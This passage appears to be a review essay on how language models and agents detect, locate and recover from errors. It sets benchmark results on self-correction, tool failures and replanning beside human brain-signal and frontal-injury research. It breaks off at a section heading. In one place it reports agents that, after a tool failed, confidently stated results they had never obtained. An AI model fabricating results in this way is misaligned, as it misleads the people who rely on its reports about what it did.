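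An error often becomes visible only some steps after it was made. For example, a solution may wrongly assume in its second step that a number is positive, and nothing looks odd until the sixth step produces a negative length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that a checker should therefore check two things about each step: whether the earlier steps support it, and whether it supports the next one. They prove that the first check alone can't always reveal the earliest sign of trouble, because two solutions can have identical results on it at every step but differ in whether one step supports the next.

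Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested how well models find the first error in their solutions and how much finding it helps them correct their answers. They gave eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters problems in maths, science and common sense. When an answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked it to name the first wrong step. They then deleted that step and everything after it, and had the model continue from there. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if the deleted part included the first error.

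When the models wrote their reasoning one marked step at a time, 60% to 80% of their choices removed the first error, compared with 30% to 45% when they wrote continuous text. Poor localization may therefore partly reflect the form of the text being checked, and isn't necessarily a fixed limit of the model.

The scoring was imperfect. Samanta and colleagues used three other models to set the reference location of each error, and those models agreed exactly on only 51% of the step-by-step solutions. Choosing a step before the error also counted as a success, because it still removed the error. But the larger models' choices clustered around the reference location, so they weren't simply choosing early steps.

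Hints about an error's location helped in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues but often hurt in Li's, probably because Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location and Li supplied the model's own guess. Li's hints lowered correction rates by more than ten points for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without, a difference too small to be good evidence that hints helped or hurt.

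### How past errors lead to new ones

An uncorrected error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a list pairing words with numbers. In each turn they saw one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

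The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that models learn to continue text to match what came before, and text with many errors is likely to contain more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it contained some.

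The scoring could penalise a model for correcting itself. An answer counted as right if it correctly added the new number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so a model that corrected the previous total would lose the point. This probably had little effect, because the models had to answer without writing out any steps and were unlikely to be able to redo a hundred additions.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not become more error-prone when their context contained earlier errors (an effect called self-conditioning), even when every earlier answer was wrong. This doesn't show that they detected the errors, because their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier answers, and removing the earlier turns also helped models that were not in thinking mode. Asking models to check their answers did not fully prevent self-conditioning. An agent may therefore avoid being misled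 by past errors by disregarding them, but this doesn't undo the effects of those errors, such as a wrong flight booking.

### When another review helps

A review can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let A be the share of answers that are right before the review, c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and i the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after review = A × (1 − i) + (1 − A) × c

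This is higher than A only if corrections outnumber spoiled answers:

(1 − A) × c > A × i

c / i > A / (1 − A)

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng propose continuing to review answers only if a review fixes more than it spoils. If 90% of the answers are already right (A = 0.9), the percentage of wrong answers fixed must be more than nine times the percentage of right answers spoiled. Out of 1,000 answers, for example, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A review that spoils 2% of the right ones loses 18, so it has to fix more than 18 of the wrong ones to be worthwhile.

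The condition gets stricter as models improve. At the correction rates in Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 would gain from a review that changed up to 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, but the limit for DeepSeek-Chat would be only 1.1%. Li did not measure how many right answers the models changed to wrong ones.

Liu and Meng measured this for seven models on maths and general reasoning questions. Repeated review raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6. It made no difference for o4-mini and lowered accuracy for the rest, including GPT-5. The three models that avoided a loss each changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut this rate from 2% to zero, which turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Fewer false alarms prevented the loss, but a substantial gain would also have required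 correcting more wrong answers.

When models in Samanta and colleagues' experiments checked their own answers once per round, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers but also 33.1% of the right ones. For a model with 900 right answers out of 1,000, that would mean about 68 justified flags and 298 false alarms. The reviews corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers and made 10.9% of the right ones wrong, so c / i was 0.57. At those rates, review would help only a model whose initial accuracy was below 36%. Revising only when all nine out of nine checks found an error lowered both rates but left their ratio almost unchanged.

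Results are much better when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five fairly recent models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to verify. Another was a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. Their counts of corrected and spoiled answers give these rates:

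| Model and task | A | c | i | c / i | A / (1 − A) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 76% | 74% | 0% | No limit | 3.1 | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large, multiple choice | 28% | 12% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.38 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple choice | 84% | 25% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.1 |

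The two tasks used slightly different review instructions, which may explain some of the contrast. But Stav and colleagues also found that, among the reasoning tasks, models gained more from review when the answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). This figure is approximate because language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

Repeating a review doesn't necessarily bring accuracy closer to 100%. If c and i stay constant, accuracy moves towards c / (c + i):

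accuracy after t rounds = L + (1 − c − i)ᵗ × (A − L), where L = c / (c + i)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. If a model starts at 90% accuracy (A = 0.9), and each round corrects 20% of its wrong answers (c = 0.20) but makes 5% of its right answers wrong (i = 0.05), accuracy falls to 87.5% after one round and 84.2% after three, approaching a limit of 80%. Real reviews may do worse, because the easiest errors are corrected first. DeepSeek-Chat stopped improving after one round, and Samanta and colleagues found that models became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds.

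### Which stages come apart

The clearest separation is between locating errors and correcting them. Models that fail to correct an error often succeed once they are told exactly where it is, so they must have been able to correct it.

The case for separating detection from correction is weaker. GPT-3.5 detected eight times as large a share of its errors as Claude 3 Haiku, but their correction rates differed by only two percentage points, well within the margin of error. A strict double dissociation would require Claude 3 Haiku to be clearly better at correction. Claude 3 Haiku did correct errors without detecting them, which shows that correction can bypass detection when a model can solve the problem again from the start. An agent can't do this after an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

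Tsui's experiments add a step that the correction loop leaves out, which is starting to check. A habit of stopping to check could help in every domain, even if the check's success depends on the task, as the results of Stav and colleagues suggest. Error correction would then have a general component and a domain-specific one. But most of these experiments used maths, so they can't establish how far either component extends.

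Several of the most striking results come from older models. Li's three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the large blind spot and self-conditioning shrink or disappear in reasoning models. The evidence that recognition and recovery can occur separately in reasoning models comes from fairly small ones released in 2025. The harm from false alarms has lasted longer, since review still lowered GPT-5's accuracy.

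## Experiments in which an agent's plan stops working

Replanning, unlike correcting an answer, often means dropping steps that contain no error. If a traveller misses the 9:40 train, her connection still runs and the walk from the station is the same, but they no longer get her to her interview by two. She has to judge whether the rest of her plan is still worth following. She can then repair it by replacing the missed train, make a new plan, or give up and ask to reschedule the interview.

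### Repair, a new plan or giving up

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when each choice is best. Let d be the share of the remaining steps that a disruption affects, either directly or because they depend on a broken step. The three options are worth

repair = V − Δ(d) − c(d) − σ × steps changed by the repair

new plan = V − p − σ × steps changed by the new plan

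giving up = W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and the repaired plan is worth Δ less. Repairing takes effort c, and planning afresh takes effort p. Each changed step carries a penalty σ, because other people or agents may have relied on the old plan. W is the value of giving up and doing something else, such as handing the task to a person. As d grows, repair gets worse while replanning and giving up stay the same, so the agent should repair when d is below some threshold and replan or give up when d is above it.

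In Tewari's illustrative settings, 30 steps are left, V = 40 and W = 30. Making a new plan takes an effort of 3 and changes 24 steps. If the disruption affects half the steps, repairing the existing plan takes an effort of 2.6, makes the plan 2.8 worse and changes about four steps.

| Option | Value if changes cost nothing | Value if each changed step costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 34.6 | 33.6 |
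| New plan | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| Giving up | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The agent should make a new plan in the first case and repair the old plan in the second. The threshold moves from 32% of the steps to 65%. If W were 35, the agent should give up in the second case.

The structure of the plan matters as much as the number of broken steps. In a 30-step plan, one broken step chosen at random affects an average of 15.5 steps (52%) if the steps form a single chain, and 3.5 (12%) if they form five separate chains of six.

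This comparison works the same way for a trip and a computer program, but several of its inputs require knowledge of the domain. An agent can read how much effort it has used from its logs, and whoever deploys it can set σ. But to estimate d, it has to know which later steps depend on the broken one and whether a coach would serve as well as the train, and to estimate Δ, it has to know how good the repaired trip would be. An agent with a perfect general rule could therefore still choose badly in an unfamiliar domain. The theory describes what an agent should do and is not evidence of what agents actually do.

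A comparison of travel-planning methods gives the theory some support. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in finished itineraries. In one method, a language model edited the itinerary directly. In another, the model translated the traveller's request into constraints and a conventional solver built a new itinerary. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model, editing succeeded on 46 of 50 trips that lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that also lost an attraction. Building a new itinerary succeeded on 47 of the first group and 46 of the second. After a single cancellation, it changed about 6.6 items, compared with one for editing. Replanning had a larger advantage when more of the trip was cancelled, as the theory predicts, but the two groups of trips used different itineraries and may not have been equally difficult.

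### Failures with and without an error message

Tewari's agent already knows that something has disrupted its plan, but real agents may not notice a disruption. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that separately varies how hard a failure is to notice and how hard it is to get around. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools for work such as booking travel, looking up share prices and controlling household devices. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four failures.

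| Failure | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, one-off | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Call the tool again |
| Explicit, lasting | The provider has removed the tool | Use other tools, or stop if there are none |
| Silent, one-off | A negative price, or weather for the wrong city | Notice, then call the tool again |
| Silent, lasting | The tool returns bad data every time | Notice, then use other tools or stop |

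The main measure is the recovery rate, which is the share of runs with a failure in which the agent makes the right response. Zhu and colleagues also report whether the agent completes the whole task, and a recovery cost:

cost = 1 − (fewest possible tool calls / calls actually made)

An agent that needed four calls but made eight would have a cost of 0.5. A failed task has a cost of 1, so a high average cost may reflect failed tasks as much as unnecessary calls.

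The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed with working tools, followed by its recovery rates when the instructions warned it that tools might fail.

| Model | Working tools | Explicit, one-off | Explicit, lasting | Silent, one-off | Silent, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 90 | 53 | 55 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 | 85 | 44 | 65 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 91 | 39 | 30 | 27 |
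| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 90 | 48 | 29 | 22 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 75 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 83 | 34 | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | 80 | 33 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42 | 81 | 26 | 13 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 58 | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| Average | 61 | 81 | 38 | 28 | 18 |

The two one-off failures give the cleanest comparison because the agent only has to call the tool again in both cases. Its recovery rate still falls from 81% to 28% when there is no error message. Most of that loss must come from failing to notice the bad data or failing to act on a suspicion. Comparing the two explicit failures isolates the difficulty of replanning, since the agent has an error message both times. Recovery falls from 81% to 38% when retrying doesn't help.

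If noticing and responding were separate stages with independent chances of success, making a failure silent should reduce the recovery rate by the same proportion in both cases. The predicted rate for silent, lasting failures would then be 38% × 28/81 = 13%, not far from the observed 18%. The same calculation is less accurate for individual models. It predicts 34% for GPT-5.5, which recovered from 21% of these failures, and 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recovered from 27%.

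If noticing errors and replanning were a single capacity, the same models should do best on every kind of failure. To a large extent they do: the same four models lead in all four columns, and the rank correlations between columns run from 0.65 to 0.88. But the models' ranking with working tools also correlates with these columns, at 0.40 to 0.85, so much of the agreement may reflect general ability. There are exceptions, such as GLM-5.1, which comes second with working tools but eighth on one-off explicit failures, behind three Qwen models that complete far fewer ordinary tasks.

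Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery is a distinct capability because it improves more slowly with model size than performance on ordinary tasks does. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on ordinary tasks but only 4.9 in recovery. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the six models came from four developers and so differ in more than size. Many recovery rates are also so low that the test can hardly distinguish a poor model from a slightly better one.

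Kraishan measured detection directly in 1,920 runs with six models. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit fault and in 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no planted fault, partly because the simulated environments produce errors of their own. If reports unrelated to a planted fault are equally common in runs that have one, agents detected about 88% of explicit faults and 44% of silent ones.

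The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning version and an instruction-tuned version from the same family. One pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruction-tuned models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The scoring makes this apparent double dissociation between noticing and replanning less convincing. Kraishan counted any different next action as replanning, although repeating the call is often the best response to a timeout. A reasoning model could also notice a problem without mentioning it. Recovery did not differ reliably between the two types of model.

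Failing to notice a silent fault did little harm in these tasks. Two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63% of the time. A missing tool lowered that figure to 40%, and no other fault clearly lowered it. The silent faults changed what the agent read but left the underlying records correct, so overlooking one might do no harm. Bad data does more damage when the agent passes it on. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the agent ended 6% to 26% of runs with a fault by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. These fabrications began when the agent accepted bad data on first seeing it, before any retry or change of plan.

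### What a warning changes

Warning models that tools may fail helped some a great deal and others hardly at all. On silent, one-off failures in ToolMaze, the warning raised recovery from 5% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 8% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while recovery went from 11% to 13% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 11% to 10% for MiniMax-M2.7. The stronger models could apparently recognise much of the bad data but did not check for it unless warned. Similarly, in Tsui's experiments, adding "Wait" led models to correct errors they had left alone.

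The warning also changed the ranking. Without it, MiniMax-M2.7 recovered from silent, one-off failures about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with it, Claude recovered three times as often. The ranking therefore depends on whether the test measures what models can do or what they do unprompted.

Even with the warning, no model did as well as it did with working tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 26% of tasks across the four failures without the warning and 46% with it, compared with 71% when nothing failed.

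Besides the statement that tools might fail, the warning contained an instruction to consider whether the data made sense, a note that other combinations of tools might work, and an instruction to stop if no approach could complete a step. Any of these could explain the gains. Zhu and colleagues did not test the warning with working tools, so its effect on false alarms is unknown. An agent that distrusts every result could often recover from tool failures but waste time rejecting good data.

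Kraishan found that adding a single line asking the agent to check each result did not change detection. He tested this only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference may come from the models or from how much the instructions explained.

### Knowing when to stop

Some ToolMaze tasks have no alternative route, so the right response to a lasting failure is to stop and report it. With the warning, GPT-5.5 did this for 86% of explicit failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26%. But when the agent could replace one group of tools with another, GPT-5.5 recovered in 5% of cases and Claude in 35%.

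A difference in readiness to stop would explain this result just as well as separate abilities for giving up and finding another route. An agent that stops whenever a tool disappears will do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second. GPT-5.5's results without the warning support this explanation. It stopped correctly in about 19% of cases and found another route in 11%. The warning made it much better at stopping and somewhat worse at continuing. In Tewari's terms, it behaved as if the warning had raised the value of giving up.

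The software around a model can change this readiness too. Yuan and colleagues included 125 trips that became impossible after a required hotel closed. The table shows how often each model's agent repaired the trips that were still possible and refused the impossible ones.

| Model | New itinerary: repaired | New itinerary: refused | Editing: repaired | Editing: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
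| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89% | 98% | 73% | 48% |

DeepSeek was much worse than Qwen at refusing impossible trips when a solver built the itinerary, but much better when the model edited the itinerary directly. This reversal is evidence against correct refusal being a fixed trait of the model. It is weaker evidence about replanning ability itself, because the solver did most of the planning in the first method.

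### Noticing an error and recovering from it

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from errors that agents make while operating a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, rather than from external problems such as tool failures. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases built from real failed attempts. Human experts identified the action that caused each failure. The researchers then replayed the attempt up to a chosen number of steps after that action, let another agent take over, and scored whether it recognised the error immediately and whether it completed the task.

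GPT-5.1 recognised 34% of errors when it worked alone and 35% when it worked with Jedi, a smaller model that helps turn its plans into actions on the screen. But five steps after the error, GPT-5.1 completed 11% of tasks alone and 29% with Jedi. Bu and colleagues conclude that agents with similar awareness of their errors can differ greatly in how well they recover.

Much of this difference arises because Jedi's help with clicking made the agent better at the tasks in general, while the agent's resilience to errors barely changed. Starting from a correct beginning, GPT-5.1 completed 23% of tasks alone and 56% with Jedi. Both rates fell by about half when the agent instead took over at a point five steps after an error.

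A fairer measure of resilience is the share of its normal success that an agent keeps after an error. Across the ten agents with published awareness scores, this share has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with awareness. Agents that notice more errors therefore tend to lose less from them, as expected if noticing errors helps recovery. However, OpenCUA-7B recognised more errors than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (46% versus 38%) but kept less of its normal success (47% versus 59%).

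Agents recovered much less often from bad plans and misjudged progress than from errors in carrying out an action, such as a misplaced click. People likewise catch slips in carrying out a plan more readily than mistakes in the plan itself.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) scored planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites. Three small models each divided a task into subgoals and tried to complete them. GPT-5 nano, one of the three, judged whether each subgoal had succeeded, so the study did not test whether the other two could detect their own failures. After repeated failure, the model decided whether to continue from the last successful step or start again, and could replan only once.

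The three models ranked differently on planning than on execution. When they wrote plans in ordinary language, about 83% of Claude Haiku 4.5's steps matched something in a human plan, compared with 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71% for GPT-5 nano. When they were given human-written plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36% of tasks, Claude 29%, and Gemini 17%. Matching a human plan is an imperfect measure of planning, though, since a plan with extra steps can still work.

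Replanning helped GPT-5 nano substantially. Its new plans resembled human plans less than its first ones did, but it completed more of their subgoals, probably because it had by then explored the website. Aghzal and colleagues did not compare this with a second attempt at the original plan, so some of the gain may come from having more time. Gemini gained very little from replanning. But 41% of its actions had no effect on the page, so it might have failed to carry out even a good new plan.

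## Brain signals, brain injury and activity inside models

Different mechanisms can produce the same test score, so researchers also look inside brains and models for signals that separate errors from correct answers. They have found such signals in both, and some carry over from one task to another. This is better evidence for a general way of registering errors than for a general ability to handle them. Injuries to the frontal lobes cause different problems in different patients.

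### Two signals after a mistake

Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes while people do a fast task. When someone presses the wrong key, the voltage over the front and middle of the head dips, reaching its lowest point about 50 milliseconds later. This dip is the error-related negativity (ERN). A positive wave further back on the head, the error positivity (Pe), follows roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the key press. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation that the ERN reflects early detection of an error and the Pe reflects conscious awareness of it.

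The ERN comes too early to be a reaction to the consequences of an error. A traveller who pressed the button for the wrong station would produce one before reading the next screen. Her brain must be comparing the action with something internal, such as what she meant to press, and this kind of comparison catches slips. Researchers still disagree about the details. Some think the ERN reflects conflict between the response just made and the correct one, which the brain is still preparing, while others think it signals that things have gone worse than expected.

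In most of these experiments, people choose between two answers. Anyone who realises that "left" was wrong immediately knows that "right" was correct, so detecting the error also locates and corrects it. The signals can therefore help show whether error detection is general, but they provide little evidence about the later stages of the correction loop.

### Whether the signals carry over between tasks

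In *The ERN is the ERN is the ERN*, Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues (2013) recorded both signals while 43 students did a flanker task, a Stroop task and a go/no-go task, in which they pressed a button for upright triangles but not for slightly tilted ones. For each signal, the researchers subtracted the voltage after correct responses from the voltage after errors, then correlated the differences across tasks.

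| Pair of tasks | ERN difference | Pe difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker and Stroop | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Flanker and go/no-go | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Stroop and go/no-go | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The ERN differences had reliabilities of 0.64 to 0.76, so Spearman's formula puts the true correlations between tasks at 0.90 to 0.99. On these figures, the three tasks measure almost exactly the same thing. Within each task, however, the ERN and Pe differences were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07 to 0.18). If one detection mechanism produced both signals, people with a large ERN should also tend to have a large Pe.

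A bigger study then did not confirm the most striking result. In *Registered replication report of the construct validity of the error-related negativity (ERN)*, Clayson, Mcdonald and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 182 people at two sites. The ERN after errors, the Pe after errors and the Pe difference agreed across tasks, but the ERN difference did not, even though it was consistent within each task.

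Anatomy may explain this pattern. Riesel and colleagues note that anatomical differences between people strongly affect the size of such voltages, so some people may have larger waves of every kind. In the replication, the ERN correlated strongly with the N2, which researchers associate with control in general, not with errors. Clayson and colleagues also couldn't show that the ERN and Pe were distinct from the visual N1, which should be unrelated to errors. Subtracting the voltage after correct responses should remove most of the influence of anatomy, and only the Pe then agreed across tasks. The Pe, which occurs later than the ERN, is therefore the better candidate for a shared signal.

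Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025), in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, tested the Pe more directly. They had 21 people judge quickly which of two fields contained more dots, and said nothing about confidence. A program then found the weights that best separated errors from correct answers in the period from 250 to 350 milliseconds after each response:

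error score = w₁ × voltage at electrode 1 + w₂ × voltage at electrode 2 + ...

Next, the same people judged whether the second of two tones was higher or lower than the first, now without time pressure, and rated their confidence. The weights from the dot task separated right from wrong answers in the tone task better than chance, about 460 to 625 milliseconds after the response. The score also tended to be higher when people were less confident, even among answers they thought were probably right. Brain activity from before the response did not carry over in this way.

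This shared signal seems more like a graded sense of confidence than an alarm. People failed to notice most of their errors in the tone task, rating 77% of them somewhere between a guess and certainly correct. The program succeeded mainly by giving low error scores to correct answers, and its scores for errors never rose reliably above the midpoint. Both tasks were also perceptual, and people's ability to judge their own answers correlates more strongly between two perceptual tasks than between a perceptual task and a memory task.

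*Domain specificity of error monitoring* (Lenzoni, Sumich and Mograbi, 2024) compared perception with memory in 38 young and 37 older adults. The perceptual version was the usual flanker task. In the memory version, people first memorised four icons. Twenty minutes later, they saw rows of five icons and reported whether the central one was among the four. The two versions used the same timing and instructions, so they differed mainly in the kind of decision.

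The ERN was about equally large in the memory and perceptual versions but peaked earlier in the perceptual one. The ERN differed more between errors and correct responses in the memory version, while the Pe differed more in the perceptual version. An analysis of activity across the whole scalp also distinguished the two versions. Lenzoni and colleagues concluded that error monitoring differs between domains.

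Their results don't exclude a shared mechanism. If one process compares the response with the evidence, it may act later when the evidence comes from memory, because remembering takes longer than seeing an arrow. Davidson and colleagues also point out that several studies, including the brain-scan study by Morales and colleagues, found activity that differed between tasks in some respects and overlapped in others. They describe a proposal that reconciles the results, in which frontal and parietal areas carry a general confidence signal and the foremost part of the frontal lobes turns it into a signal specific to the task.

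### Why a larger signal is not better control

The ERN may not measure how well someone monitors their errors. In the experiment by Riesel and colleagues, neither signal was reliably related to how many errors students made or how much they slowed down afterwards, although with 43 students the study could have missed a weak relationship. Park, Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Task-specific relationships between error-related ERPs and behavior*, recorded 180 people on the same three kinds of task and found that the relationship between the signals and later behaviour depended on the task.

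Meyer and Hajcak (2019), in *A review examining the relationship between individual differences in the error-related negativity*, note that the same person has a larger ERN and slows down more after errors when instructions emphasise accuracy over speed. They explain that it is a common mistake to infer from this that people with a larger ERN have better control than others. In their analogy, any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster, but the fastest typists are often the most accurate because they are the most skilled.

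Comparisons between people give mixed results. In two studies, students with high working memory had a larger ERN than students with low working memory, but both studies compared only the top and bottom quarters, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is. Fourteen studies found a smaller ERN in people with ADHD, while eleven did not, including one that found a larger ERN.

More than 50 studies have found a larger ERN in anxious people, and researchers have repeatedly found the same in people with obsessive–compulsive disorder. The ERN also grows when experimenters punish errors or evaluate people's performance, so Meyer and Hajcak suggest that it partly reflects how much an error matters to the person. In their data on 291 six-year-olds, a larger ERN was associated with better parent-rated control and, independently, with shyness. A large ERN could therefore reflect good monitoring,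 distress about mistakes, or both.

### A network for difficult tasks

The ERN most likely comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, which borders or belongs to a network that becomes more active in almost any difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan named it the multiple-demand network. According to *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, the same frontal and parietal regions respond when people hold information in mind, switch tasks, inhibit a response, monitor conflict or solve a new problem. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* describes nine patches of cortex, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. The exact pattern of activity varies with the demand, but the patterns overlap strongly.

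Brain injury provides evidence that the network matters for performance and doesn't merely respond to effort. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* cites studies in which patients who had more of these regions destroyed had lost more fluid intelligence, the ability to think abstractly and solve new problems. Damage to nearby language regions did not have this effect.

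This is the best evidence from the brain for a general capacity, but the capacity isn't specific to errors. The network responds to hard problems whether or not anything has gone wrong. People who lose part of it may replan badly because they have become worse at solving new problems of every kind.

### What frontal injuries impair

Duncan's research group studies a failure called goal neglect, in which a person can describe the rules of a task but does not act on them. *Binet's Error* describes one of the group's tests. Pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession, and people have to report only the letters on the right, switching sides when they see a particular cue. They can pass strict tests of whether they understand and remember these instructions, yet still fail to follow them.

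Extreme cases of goal neglect occur after frontal damage, but MRC CBU, a brain research institute in Cambridge, reports that healthy people also neglect goals when a task is new and complex, and that this is closely related to fluid intelligence. In goal neglect, a person knows a standard but doesn't use it. The traveller might know that weekday trains leave at different times, yet never use that fact to check the timetable on her phone. The models that recognised bad data mainly after a warning behaved similarly, but this doesn't show whether the causes are alike.

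Shallice and Burgess's three patients did well on intelligence tests but could not organise a set of errands. They typically spent too long on one task and neglected the rest. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They proposed that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them reminded them. On this account, the patients could make a plan but had lost the ability to return to it at the right moment, which the correction loop needs for monitoring and resuming.

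These patients seem to contradict the link between frontal damage and intelligence. Duncan's answer, given in *Binet's Error*, is that intelligence tests measure learned knowledge as well as fluid intelligence. A patient who has lost much of their fluid intelligence may still get a normal total score because of their vocabulary and general knowledge.

Duncan later tested this idea with Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. When they compared patients with healthy people of equal fluid intelligence, the patients no longer did worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. They still did worse on other tests, including one much like the Six Elements test that used hotel jobs as tasks. These problems seemed to come from damage to the right front part of the frontal lobes. A loss of fluid intelligence can therefore explain why patients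 keep sorting cards by an old rule, but not why they fail to divide their time among several jobs.

Stuss and Alexander (2007), in *Is there a dysexecutive syndrome?*, divide the effects of frontal injury further. They argue that patients do not share one general disorder of control, and that damage in different places impairs three different processes:

- Energization is getting a response started and keeping it going. Patients with damage near the top of the midline respond slowly.
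- Task setting is establishing which response goes with which stimulus. It suffers most after damage to the outer left side.
- Monitoring is checking the task over time and adjusting behaviour. It suffers most after damage to the outer right side.

In one test of monitoring, people waited varying lengths of time for a signal. Healthy people respond faster after a long wait, because the signal becomes more likely to come next as the wait goes on. Patients with damage on the right side of the brain did not speed up, as if they were not keeping track of how the trial was going.

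Stuss and Alexander's argument supports the component view, since each process contributes to many tasks but injury can impair it separately. However, their components don't match the stages of the correction loop. For example, failing to speed up after a long wait is a failure of monitoring, but it isn't the same as missing an error. Strokes and tumours also rarely damage just one region, so the boundaries between the processes are approximate. Roca and colleagues' results suggest that part of what looks like a specific deficit may come from a loss of fluid intelligence.

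### Directions that make a model backtrack

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a language model than injury does in a brain. As the model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A *direction* is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. To find one that might cause backtracking, meaning that the model abandons its current line of reasoning and tries another, researchers can subtract one average from another:

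direction = average activations just before backtracking − average activations elsewhere

They then add a multiple of this direction while the model is writing, which is known as steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

If adding the direction makes backtracking more frequent and subtracting it makes backtracking rarer, the direction affects the behaviour and doesn't just accompany it.

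In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Using 500 tasks in ten categories, they found directions in the models' internal activity that controlled backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and other habits of reasoning. Because each direction came from many kinds of task combined, the experiment did not test whether a direction found in one domain works in another.

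In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where backtracking comes from. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, a base model trained only to predict text, with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. From the base model's activations they derived a direction that made the reasoning model backtrack when they added it, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect.

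The representation therefore existed before reasoning training, but the model began responding to it only afterwards. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed the representation. They also found that the direction did more than make words such as "wait" more likely. The base model may have acquired the direction from text in which writers express doubt or change their minds, though the experiment doesn't establish what it represents.

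In a second paper from 2025, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used a reasoning model to decide when to steer a base model towards particular kinds of reasoning step. On maths problems, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models without changing the base model's parameters. At least in maths, much of what reasoning training adds may be the ability to use existing skills at the right time.

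Steering makes a model reconsider its work whether or not the last step was wrong, much as adding "Wait" after an answer does. The model still has to find any error itself, so neither the backtracking direction nor the steering method detects errors.

### Internal signs of a wrong answer

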